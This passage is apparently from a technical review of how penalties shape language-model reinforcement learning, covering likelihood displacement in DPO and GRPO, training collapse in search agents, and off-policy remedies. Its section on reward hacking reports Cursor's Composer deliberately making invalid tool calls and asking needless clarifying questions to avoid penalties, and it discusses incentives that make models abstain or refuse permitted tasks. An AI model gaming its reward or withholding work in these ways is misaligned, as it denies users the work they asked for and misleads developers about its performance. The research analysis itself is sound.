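Zhu and colleagues also report that performance declined noticeably when they continued penalties-only training for hundreds of updates. The 300 steps used by Tang and colleagues may therefore have reached a stage that Zhu and colleagues' main results don't cover. Tang and colleagues also split each batch into smaller pieces, which gave them four times as many updates per batch. The later updates in each batch therefore used answers generated before the earlier updates had changed the model.

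### Heavier penalties in ordinary training

Developers rarely train on penalties alone, so it is more practical to ask how much weight penalties should have relative to rewards. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) studied this at Meta in *Don't Let Gains FADE*. They used 25,000 competitive programming problems and worked mainly with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had first taught to write out its reasoning.

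Decugis and colleagues started from GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Rewards and penalties then balance within each group. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so the totals are +1.5 and −1.5. They then divided the negative advantages by a number $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.5$, each penalty doubles and the total for the wrong answers becomes −3.

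Heavier penalties sped up early learning and kept entropy higher. Later, the reward began to decline and ordinary GRPO caught up. The table gives pass@1 and pass@100 as percentages, after each method's results had levelled off. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems, and AIME tests whether the training carried over to mathematics.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Doubled penalties |
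|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 15.2 / 52.2 | 37.4 / 62.5 | 35.7 / 60.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 21.9 / 71.2 | 52.6 / 80.6 | 53.4 / 79.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.6 / 78.1 | 37.9 / 81.4 | 43.1 / 79.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.3 / 70.8 | 24.6 / 68.3 | 26.6 / 66.0 |

Doubled penalties gave a lower pass@100 than GRPO on all four tests, but higher single-attempt accuracy on three. The pass@100 differences are only 1 to 2.3 points, and on AIME they are within the margin of error. So at this weighting the model ended with slightly less variety than under GRPO, though on three tests it still had more than before training.

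The loss was larger when they used the raw reward with no baseline. The model solved about 30% of the training problems at first, so penalties outweighed rewards by more than two to one. On LiveCodeBench v5, pass@1 reached only 40.7% and pass@100 fell to 69.8%, slightly below its level before training. Jain's formula for Cursor's Tab model has no baseline either, so its balance between penalties and rewards depends on how often users accept a suggestion and on the size of each reward.

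Decugis and colleagues also found that entropy did not predict pass@100. Pass@100 depended instead on the ratio of rewards to penalties. A developer who sees steady entropy therefore can't conclude that the model still has many good solutions available.

The paper's equation for the change in entropy conflicts with its measurements, which are the better guide. As printed in both the main text and the appendix, the equation implies that heavier penalties push entropy down, whereas the text and the measurements show that they keep it up. The equation also implies that giving every output the same reward would change entropy on average, although the expected update in that case is zero.

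### A change in one direction

To explain the later loss of variety, Decugis and colleagues compared the model's weights before and after training. They focused on the output head, the layer that produces the logits. In the 7B model, this layer turns an internal state of 3,584 numbers into logits for about 152,000 tokens.

The change to this layer can be complicated, with different features of the internal state affecting different tokens, or it can be rank one, meaning that a single combination of features raises or lowers a single fixed pattern of tokens. Singular value decomposition splits any change into rank-one parts and measures how much of the total lies in the largest.

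After 500 steps, the largest pattern made up more than 90% of the change under both GRPO and heavier penalties. Its share later fell to 62% under GRPO, compared with 78% and 96% in two runs with heavier penalties. The output head accounted for under 10% of the change to the whole model under GRPO, but about 90% or more when penalties dominated.

The pattern lowered the logits of more than 99.9% of the vocabulary, including Chinese, Russian, Thai and Arabic text, which favoured the few tokens useful for code. A model can learn this quickly, which would explain the early gains, but the pattern doesn't help much in choosing between two algorithms.

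The proposed cause is that wrong answers have less in common than right ones. Decugis and colleagues removed the dominant direction from the internal states and compared what remained. States from correct answers were mostly three to four times as strongly correlated with one another as states from failed answers. When an update adds up many unrelated failures, their separate effects largely cancel, leaving only what the failures share.

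An intervention supports this account. During training, the researchers periodically moved the last four layers back towards their original weights. The model trained with doubled penalties lost most of its gains, and its pass@1 fell back to the starting level. The GRPO model benefited from the same treatment, so its learning can't have depended on those layers as much.

The effect was weaker in a 32-billion-parameter model, where the largest pattern made up 46% of the change with heavier penalties and 2% with GRPO. Decugis and colleagues attribute this to scale. But that run used a $\delta$ of 0.8, which made penalties only 1.25 times as heavy, so the milder weighting may also have contributed.

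### Endpoint probing

These experiments compare whole training runs, whereas Wang and colleagues separated the contributions of penalties and rewards within one run. Their method, endpoint probing, takes answers written by the final model and tests at each earlier checkpoint whether the penalties are pushing the model towards those answers.

Let $L_{\text{end}}$ be the average negative log-probability of those final answers, which falls as they become more likely. Let $L$ be the part of the training objective under study, for example the penalties alone. The score at a checkpoint with weights $\theta_t$ is

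$$s_t = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{end}}(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t)$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the score is positive, a small training step that lowers $L$ also lowers $L_{\text{end}}$ and brings the model closer to its eventual answers; if it is negative, the step moves the model away from them. Since gradients add, the scores for rewards and penalties sum to the score for the whole objective. Wang and colleagues compared the scores with the actual effect of single steps in DPO and PPO and found an almost perfect linear relationship.

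The penalties-only result came from training Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to forget 200 examples. The training method, negative preference optimization, reduces the penalty on an unwanted answer as its probability falls below the probability a reference model gives it. Training lasted 70 steps, and the score was positive at every checkpoint examined.

The PPO runs, in which penalties worked against the rewards, used general chat prompts with Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B. The GRPO run, which had a similar result, trained a Gemma model to call software functions. In PPO, the penalties slightly outweighed the rewards, so the total was just below zero. The updates were not small, but they mostly changed the model in ways unrelated to the final answers.

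This restraining effect is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that entropy fell more slowly under GRPO than under rewards alone. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that pushing a model away from the final answers does not necessarily push it towards better ones.

Wang and colleagues found that the role of penalties in DPO changed during training. On prompts from a separate dataset related to the training data, rewards for chosen answers first drove the model towards its final behaviour, while penalties for rejected answers held it back. Later, these roles reversed. The finished model won fewer comparisons when the researchers removed the restraining side, whether that meant dropping the penalties early or the rewards late.

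### How much penalty, and when

In the studies that tried different mixtures, penalties worked best with some reward added. Zhu and colleagues kept penalties at full strength and gave rewards a tenth of their usual weight. On MATH, this matched PPO's 76.6% at pass@1 and reached 96.7% at pass@256, without the decline they had seen in long penalties-only training. Tang and colleagues, working with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, found that the ratio of penalty weight to reward weight mattered more than the absolute size of either weight. Of the ratios they tried, giving penalties twice the weight of rewards produced the best validation results.

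Even a little reward may protect a model that penalties alone would damage. When Tang and colleagues also applied the one-tenth weighting to the distilled model, it averaged 60.9% over five tests, compared with 60.1% for DAPO. But these figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they would not show a later decline.

Researchers agree less about timing. Tang and colleagues start by doubling the weight of penalties on likely tokens and of rewards on unlikely ones, then return the weights to normal over 200 steps. Keeping the extra weight throughout lowered the average score on three mathematics tests from 53.2% to 51.8%. FADE, a method from Decugis and colleagues, does nearly the opposite. It starts with rewards and penalties balanced and strengthens penalties only when entropy falls below a target.

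On LiveCodeBench v6, FADE reached 40.7% pass@1 and 68.2% pass@100, compared with 37.4% and 62.5% for GRPO. However, FADE also gives more weight to difficult problems. A version of GRPO that changed only this weighting, and kept it fixed, reached 40.3% and 66.0%, so the timing of penalties accounts for at most 0.4 points of the gain in pass@1 and 2.2 points of the gain in pass@100.

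## How penalties can damage good answers and make training collapse

A penalty can lower the probability of an answer that nobody marked as bad. Good and bad answers to a prompt often share most of their words, and the network represents them by similar lists of numbers, so an update that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. Rewards for good answers usually offset this, but in some runs they don't, and the model stops giving its good answers or stops producing readable text.

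### Likelihood displacement

DPO often makes the chosen answers less likely. Several research groups had noticed this before *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named it likelihood displacement. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls from −10 to −15 and the rejected answer's falls from −10 to −30, the gap grows by 15 and the loss improves, although both answers are now less likely. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be better or worse than either.

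Razin and colleagues studied the problem using single-word answers. Their prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement, and each DPO run used one prompt, one chosen word and one rejected word. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

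This can happen because the model computes every logit from the same internal state, as the dot product of that state and a vector for the token. If training adjusted each logit separately, a DPO step would raise the logit of "No", lower that of "Never" by the same amount and leave the others unchanged. Instead, training widens the gap between the two logits by moving the internal state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", which cancels out whatever the two vectors have in common.

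Suppose the vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (3, 1) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes", where the first entry represents negation. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 0). A step in that direction changes the three logits by −2, −3 and +2. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both. Real vectors have thousands of entries, and training changes them too, but Razin and colleagues prove in a simplified model that how well each token's vector aligns with this difference determines which tokens gain most.

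For longer answers, the internal states matter as well. Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of two answers with the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\ \sum_{k'} h^-_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^+_k \Big\|^2$$

Here $h^+_k$ is the internal state from which the model predicts token $k$ of the chosen answer, and $h^-_{k'}$ is the corresponding state for token $k'$ of the rejected answer. The angle brackets denote the dot product. Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs in a public preference dataset by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen answers lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen answers gained probability. The number of words that differed between the two answers did not predict the effect.

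The consequences were more serious when Razin and colleagues tried to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Refusals were preferred to compliant answers, and a reward model chose between answers of the same kind. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training had mostly penalised one refusal in favour of another.

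The models had written these answers themselves just before training, so displacement can happen even with fresh answers. The better a model already behaves, the more often both of its answers will be good, so continuing to train it this way will penalise good answers more often.

Razin and colleagues avoided the drop by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers also prevented the drop and used all the data, but raised refusal rates less.

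Displacement rarely stops on its own. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. A modified loss, which pushes an answer's probability back up more strongly the further it falls, cut that share to 4.21%.

### Correct steps in wrong answers

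Displacement also occurs in GRPO, even though GRPO samples its answers from a recent policy and can reward several good ones at once. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each mathematics question, made one GRPO update, and measured how the log-probability of the correct answers changed. They restored the original weights before the next question. The correct answers to many questions became less likely with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and barely more likely with two Qwen models. The researchers call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement.

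To isolate the effect of penalties, Deng, Ren and colleagues repeated the updates with every negative advantage set to zero. The correct answers generally gained much more, often several times as much where GRPO had done worst. But with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, some correct answers gained less without penalties. In full training of that model, removing penalties lowered the average score on five mathematics tests from 41.14% to 39.84%. Penalties can therefore hold back the correct answers in a group and still improve the model's performance on new problems.

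The questions with the least improvement often had wrong answers that were nearly right. One question asks how many numbers are both odd and a prime below 30. A wrong answer lists the primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and counts eight instead of nine. GRPO penalises the tokens in the correct list of primes as heavily as those in the mistake. The penalty for a wrong answer is also largest when most answers in its group are correct. A single wrong answer in a group of eight has an advantage of −2.65, compared with −0.38 for each wrong answer when there are seven.

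The proposed remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), scores each token in a wrong answer by how much penalising it would harm the correct answers in the same group. The score is high if the model's internal states and prediction errors at that token resemble those in the correct answers. In the prime-number example, "odd", "prime" and "intersection" score highly. Training then reduces the penalty on high-scoring tokens. In the single-update test, removing the penalty from these tokens helped the correct answers to every question, and helped much more than removing it from the same number of random tokens.

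The evidence that NTHR improves accuracy is weaker. It raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 41.14% to 41.94%, and most of that gain amounts to solving one more AIME problem. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 33.88% to 36.30%, largely because of a 12.5-point gain on AMC, a small set of competition problems. Its scores on MATH500 and Olympiad fell.

### The collapse of search agents

An agent takes several actions before it finishes, and a penalty for the final result applies to all of them. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied this in Qwen2.5 models learning to answer factual questions with a search engine. The model writes a query, software inserts the retrieved documents into the text, and the model searches again or answers. Only a correct final answer earns a reward. Under ordinary GRPO, training collapsed within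 300 steps for all four models tested (two sizes, each with and without instruction training).

The damage began long before the reward fell. At first the reward rose while the likelihood of correct answers stayed almost flat. From about step 60 to step 120, that likelihood fell slowly, but the reward kept rising and the gradients remained a normal size. A developer who watched only those two measures would have seen no sign of a problem. After step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients grew rapidly and the reward began to decline. The gradients then exploded and training collapsed. By then the model was already producing random tokens.

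Deng, Li and colleagues call this a death spiral. As the model becomes less confident in its answers, their tokens become less probable, and the factor $1-\pi_y$ in the softmax formula makes each penalty on them larger. The larger penalties reduce the model's confidence further. Between steps 120 and 140, a single GRPO update made the correct answers less likely for more than half of the questions tested. Entropy rose slowly and then surged before the collapse, so here the increase was a sign of damage rather than useful variety. Answer length and the number of valid searches hardly changed.

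Meanwhile, more of the wrong answers began with a good search. Deng, Li and colleagues counted the first search in a wrong answer as correct if it found the same documents as the search in a correct answer. The share of wrong answers with a correct first search reached about 50% around step 110 and about 60% by step 140. GRPO penalised these searches together with the mistakes that followed them.

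Shared searches alone can explain why the likelihood stalled, but not why it fell. If all eight rollouts contain exactly the same query, their advantages add up to zero and the query's probability doesn't change. If all the correct rollouts and 60% of the wrong ones contain it, the net push is still upwards, but only 40% as strong as it would be if no wrong rollout contained it.

The likelihood of correct answers falls only if penalties on other tokens spill over onto them. According to the paper's theorem, this happens when the model represents wrong answers similarly to correct ones and also gives the wrong answers a low probability. Searching helps lower that probability because the model didn't write the retrieved documents. The models gave their own responses a lower probability with each further round of search.

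The remedy, LLDS, adds a term to the training loss whenever an action in a good answer becomes less likely than it was before the update. The term is the sum of the decreases in the log-probabilities of the action's tokens, ignoring any increases. For example, if the log-probabilities of three tokens change by −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1, their total falls and the term is 0.4. If the second change were +0.5, the total would rise and the term would be zero.

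The term must be strong enough to prevent collapse. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct collapsed around step 200 without it and around step 220 with a weight of 0.01. With a weight of 0.2, the model was still stable at step 500, and the other three models also trained without collapsing.

Deng, Li and colleagues report average scores on seven question-answering tests that are 45.2% higher for the 3B base model and 37.1% higher for the 7B base model than those of GRPO's best checkpoint before collapse. The 7B model's average rose from 0.350 to 0.480. The 3B model's published average rose from 0.312 to 0.440, which is a gain of 41%, so the 45.2% appears to be an error.

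The 3B result also depended on a variant of LLDS that encouraged the model to search more than once by protecting the final answer less. The basic version reached only 0.360, a gain of 15%, so more than half of the improvement came from switching to the variant. The GRPO scores come from an earlier paper, which allowed four rounds of interaction instead of three.

### Stored answers and unlimited penalties

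When training uses fresh samples from the model, penalties for a bad answer become rarer as the model produces it less often. If training lowers the answer's probability from 10% to 0.1%, the penalties become a hundred times rarer. But if the answer is stored in a fixed dataset, each pass through the data penalises it again at almost full strength, however improbable it has become.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, write out the objective for this kind of training. Let $\mu$ be the older policy that produced the data, $\pi$ the policy in training, $Y^+$ the outputs $y$ with a reward of +1 and $Y^-$ those with −1. Applying the ordinary policy gradient to the old data maximises, on average,

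$$J = \sum_{y \in Y^+} \mu(y) \log \pi(y) - \sum_{y \in Y^-} \mu(y) \log \pi(y)$$

The sum over rewarded outputs has a maximum, which the policy reaches by imitating them. The penalty term has no limit, because a log-probability has no lower bound. An output with a probability of one in a million has a log-probability of −13.8, and one with a probability of one in a trillion has −27.6. Users would never notice the difference, but it improves the objective as much as a fall from certainty to one in a million. Training can therefore keep improving $J$ by suppressing the same outputs further, which eventually damages other outputs because they all depend on the same weights.

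When Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on stored answers to school mathematics problems, the model improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its outputs lacked the phrase that was supposed to introduce the final answer.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) found that before training collapsed, penalised tokens had become far less likely than when the model sampled them, whereas in stable runs they stayed about as likely. The experiment made 1,024 updates to Qwen2.5-Math-7B using answers from a single frozen version of the model. GRPO's usual limit, known as clipping, stops penalising a token once its probability has fallen by 20%. With that limit, training was stable but levelled off at a lower accuracy. With much looser limits, the model learned quickly and then collapsed.

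Tian and colleagues then tried removing different tokens from the updates. Removing tokens whose probability had fallen by a factor of more than 10,000 did not prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens that came after them did. Suppose a wrong answer has 500 tokens, and the current model would almost never write the hundredth. The last 400 then follow text that the model almost never produces. GRPO still penalises those 400 tokens because it compares only each token's own probability with its earlier value.

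The method discards any penalised answer that contains even one such token. It needed only four large batches of answers for a run in which standard GRPO collects 1,024 smaller ones. It matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy on four of five models and trained about 1.5 times as fast on average.

Stale data is more dangerous when each update is large, because the policy moves further from the version that produced the data. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of updates $S$ between refreshes of the model that generates the answers. Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters stayed stable as long as the product $S\eta$ was below a roughly constant limit, so doubling $S$ required halving the learning rate. In the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse was roughly proportional to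 $1/\eta$. Halving the learning rate may therefore prevent a collapse or only delay it until about twice as many updates, and a long period of rising reward isn't enough to tell which.

*GAC* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Training stayed stable when there was no lag between generating and using the answers. When this lag, or staleness, was set to 8, 16 and 32, training collapsed around steps 220, 150 and 130 respectively, and didn't recover when continued. In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026), which trained code models on stored data, a model that eventually collapsed at a higher learning rate was stable at a lower one but didn't improve. These experiments used both rewards and penalties, so the evidence that penalties cause the damage comes mainly from Le Roux and colleagues and from Tian and colleagues.

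### What each remedy gives up

| Remedy | Effect on penalties for old outputs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data | An output draws fewer penalties as it becomes rarer | Old data can't be reused; production data requires a new release |
| Clipping | The penalty on a token stops after a set fall in its probability | Nothing more to learn from that token until the next sampling |
| KL penalty | A counterforce grows as the policy moves away from the reference | Slower learning and another setting to tune |
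| Tapered weights | The penalty shrinks along with the output's probability | Long wrong answers may soon count for almost nothing |
| Lower baseline | All penalties shrink, and training partly imitates the old outputs | Less information from mistakes, and some copying of mediocre outputs |

Fresh data deals with the unlimited penalty but not with displacement. It is also rarely exactly on-policy, because developers usually generate answers with one program and train with another, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this mismatch as a source of error separate from staleness, so refreshing the data more often doesn't remove it.

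*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that clipping keeps GRPO stable on moderately old data. In its tests, training collapsed without clipping, but removing importance weighting (GRPO's correction by the ratio of current to old probability) made almost no difference. A much wider clipping range often sped up learning without causing instability, except when all the data came from the initial model. The usual range can be too narrow for old data. When Le Roux and colleagues trained with PPO on stored answers, most of the data soon fell outside the range and the model stopped improving.

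Tapered weights make the penalty on an old answer fade as the answer becomes less likely, as happens when training on fresh data. Le Roux and colleagues keep rewards at full weight and multiply each penalty by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, capped at 1. If a wrong answer is now a hundredth as likely as when the model produced it, its penalty has a hundredth of its original weight. They prove that the objective then has an upper limit, and that any fixed minimum weight on penalties would remove that limit. With tapered weights, accuracy was highest when rewarded answers had only 10 to 20% of the total weight and penalties the rest, and it was much lower when training used rewarded answers alone.

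The taper could be too severe for long answers, because it multiplies the ratios of all the tokens together. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% less likely, the whole answer's ratio is about 0.00004 and its penalty almost disappears. The answers in Le Roux and colleagues' experiments had at most 512 tokens, but an agent may write many more.

The taper also requires the developer to store the old probabilities. *ASymPO* (2026) avoids this by scaling each answer's loss according to its current log-probability. The paper shows that without an adjustment of this kind, old penalised answers can dominate the loss even though the advantages add up to zero.

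Lowering the baseline works because baselines leave the average update unchanged only when the data is on-policy. Suppose four stored answers have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. With the mean of 0.5 as the baseline, the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Lowering the baseline to 0.4 changes them to +0.6, +0.6, −0.4 and −0.4, which adds a small push towards all four answers to the original update. Yao and colleagues show that this push acts like a KL penalty towards the old policy. With a baseline of 0, no answer is penalised.

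### Where training on old data settles

Preventing a collapse doesn't guarantee a good result. Yao and colleagues give an example with three actions worth 0, 0.8 and 1, which the old policy chose with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The average reward is 0.58. Multiplying each action's advantage over that average by the action's frequency in the data gives pushes of −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042. The action worth 0.8 gets a stronger push than the best one because the old policy chose it more often, so training on this data converges on the 0.8 action. With fresh data, its advantage would shrink as it became more common and the average reward approached 0.8.

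In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, a theoretical analysis, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) ask which updates would at least leave the best policy unchanged if training had already found it. They prove that, for a broad class of methods, only two kinds do. One weights each output by the full product of its token ratios, without a cap. This gives the correct update on average, but the product varies so much that the noise typically grows exponentially with output length.

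The other possibility combines a KL penalty with a suitable baseline, such as the group mean. Each output's reward becomes

$$r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The baseline is the average of these adjusted rewards. As a bad output becomes less likely, its adjusted reward rises, which gives the penalty a finite target. Suppose a good output earns 1, a bad one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The pressure stops when the odds of the bad output against the good one have fallen to $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of their value in the reference model. At that point both outputs have the same adjusted reward and every advantage is zero, so it no longer matters which policy produced the data.

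Developers who reuse old data therefore have a reason to keep the KL penalty, even though many have dropped it for problems with checkable answers. But the penalty also keeps the bad output from disappearing completely. If 14% is still too much, the developer must lower $\beta$, which lets the policy move further from the reference model.

Cao and colleagues also explain why a lower baseline helps in this setting. Without it, their guarantee requires the old data to cover the behaviour of every policy that training might consider. With a slightly lower baseline, the data only needs to cover a good policy, and training is guaranteed to do almost as well as that policy. Imitating old outputs keeps the model away from behaviour that the data barely covers.

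Both guarantees assume that the same actions always lead to the same text. This is true when a model only writes an answer, since each new token is added to the text so far, but not when it works with a user or a tool whose replies vary. The group mean also requires several scored answers to the same prompt, and a deployed coding agent usually gets a reaction to only one.

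## How a model can avoid penalties without improving

A model can reduce its penalties by failing less often or by attempting less. Suppose a successful attempt earns $a$, a failed one earns $-b$, and abstaining (making no attempt) earns 0. If the attempt succeeds with probability $p$, its expected reward is $pa-(1-p)b$, which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Training for a higher average reward therefore favours abstaining whenever the chance of success is below this threshold. Doubling the penalty raises the threshold unless the reward is doubled too. A developer who increases only the penalty may then see fewer mistakes because the model abstains more often, even if it is no better at the task.

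### Silence in Cursor's Tab model

Cursor uses this effect on purpose. In Jain's simplified account of the Tab reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive average reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 0.25/(0.75 + 0.25), or 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance is worth 0.15 on average, so Tab should show it, and one with a 10% chance is worth −0.15, so Tab should stay silent. If Cursor changed the penalty to −0.75, the threshold would rise to 50%. The suggestion with a 40% chance would then be worth −0.15, and Tab would learn to withhold it. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

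It is often best for Tab to suggest nothing, because a wrong suggestion is distracting and the code on the screen may not contain enough information to predict the programmer's next edit, however good the model is. One way to withhold suggestions is to filter them afterwards. Jain cites a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, a competing product, which found a small separate model that scored each situation on 11 features and hid the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to decide when to make a suggestion, so that the decision could draw on everything the model represents about the code.

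The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, but its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. That is a real improvement for the programmer, but the acceptance rate alone couldn't have established it, because a model that made only suggestions that were almost certain to be accepted would have an even higher rate and be nearly useless.

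### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Composer learned to abstain in ways the company did not want. These are examples of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. In a formula without a baseline, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0, because the example contributes nothing to the update in either case. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, a model with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6 if it attempts the task and 0 if it makes an invalid call.

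This can happen even if nothing rewards the broken call. Penalties shift probability from failed attempts to other outputs, including the broken call. In an update like the one Jain gives for Tab, the broken call's logit rises on average whenever the attempts' average reward is negative.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken tool calls and treating them as negative examples. If a broken call receives the same penalty as a failed attempt, an attempt with any chance of success has a higher expected reward than a broken call. This penalty is easy to justify because broken tool calls are never useful.

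Clarifying questions are harder to deal with because they are sometimes the best response. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to avoid the penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing would have kept falling steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward function to stabilise the behaviour. Jackson and colleagues don't give the new function.

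Cursor also argues that real users make reward hacking easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. The episode with the questions supports this only in part, because Cursor found the problem by monitoring the model's behaviour, and a user who gets an unnecessary question may simply answer it instead of complaining. The same problem affects one of Composer's published results, the 2.28% rise in the share of edits that stayed in the code. A model can raise that share by writing better edits or by leaving out risky ones, so the figure means little without the number of edits made.

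### Answering "I don't know"

Most tests of language models have the opposite fault and discourage abstaining too strongly. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". The penalty $b$ is then zero, so the threshold is zero and a guess is always worth making. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep confidently stating falsehoods partly because developers tune and select them by their scores on such tests. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

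OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if each error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −0.04 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −0.51 |

Accuracy is slightly higher for o4-mini, but gpt-5-thinking-mini scores far higher in the last column, which subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would score 0 in that column and beat both. Penalizing errors therefore removes the incentive to guess, but it also rewards a model for never answering, unless the model is right often enough on the questions it does answer.

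Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$ and abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 therefore correspond to thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. They were overconfident, and a threshold helps only if a model can estimate its own chance of being right.

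Smaller models may not apply the threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a one-line instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Because the wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did, a developer who sees a model abstain more can't assume that it has become better at identifying questions it would get wrong.

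Those experiments put the penalty in the prompt. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) puts it in the training reward instead, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong one. Different values of $\lambda$ produced models with different attitudes to risk. Models trained for a single value did better than one model trained for all of them, which suggests that training teaches a model a particular level of caution more easily than it teaches the model to adjust its caution to the size of the penalty. The paper recommends work on penalising unnecessary abstention.

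*TIAR* (2026) notes that the common rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer set the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being correct, however difficult the questions are. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 40% of the time, each attempt earns −0.2 on average, so training steers it towards abstaining even though it still produces plenty of correct answers to learn from. *TIAR* makes the reward for abstaining depend on the model's current success rate on each question. The reward is 1 when every attempt fails and 0 when half of them succeed.

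Once abstaining becomes common, it can be hard to reverse. If GRPO samples eight answers to a question and all are "I don't know", every advantage is zero, so nothing encourages a new attempt. If one of the eight is a failed attempt, its reward is −1 and the mean is −0.125. The failed attempt then has an advantage of −0.875 and each abstention +0.125 (before any division by the standard deviation), so training reinforces abstaining. Even if the model later becomes able to solve the problem, perhaps through training on other tasks, it may never make the attempt that would earn a reward.

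*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of this collapse, in which the KL penalty can also stop constraining the model. It presents the result as a caveat to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. Its fix resembles an earlier method that gives separate rewards for a correct answer and an accurate statement of confidence, and the paper finds that correctness must be weighted more heavily. Because the model states its confidence, the developer can choose the threshold for answering after training and change it without retraining.

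### Refusing harmless requests

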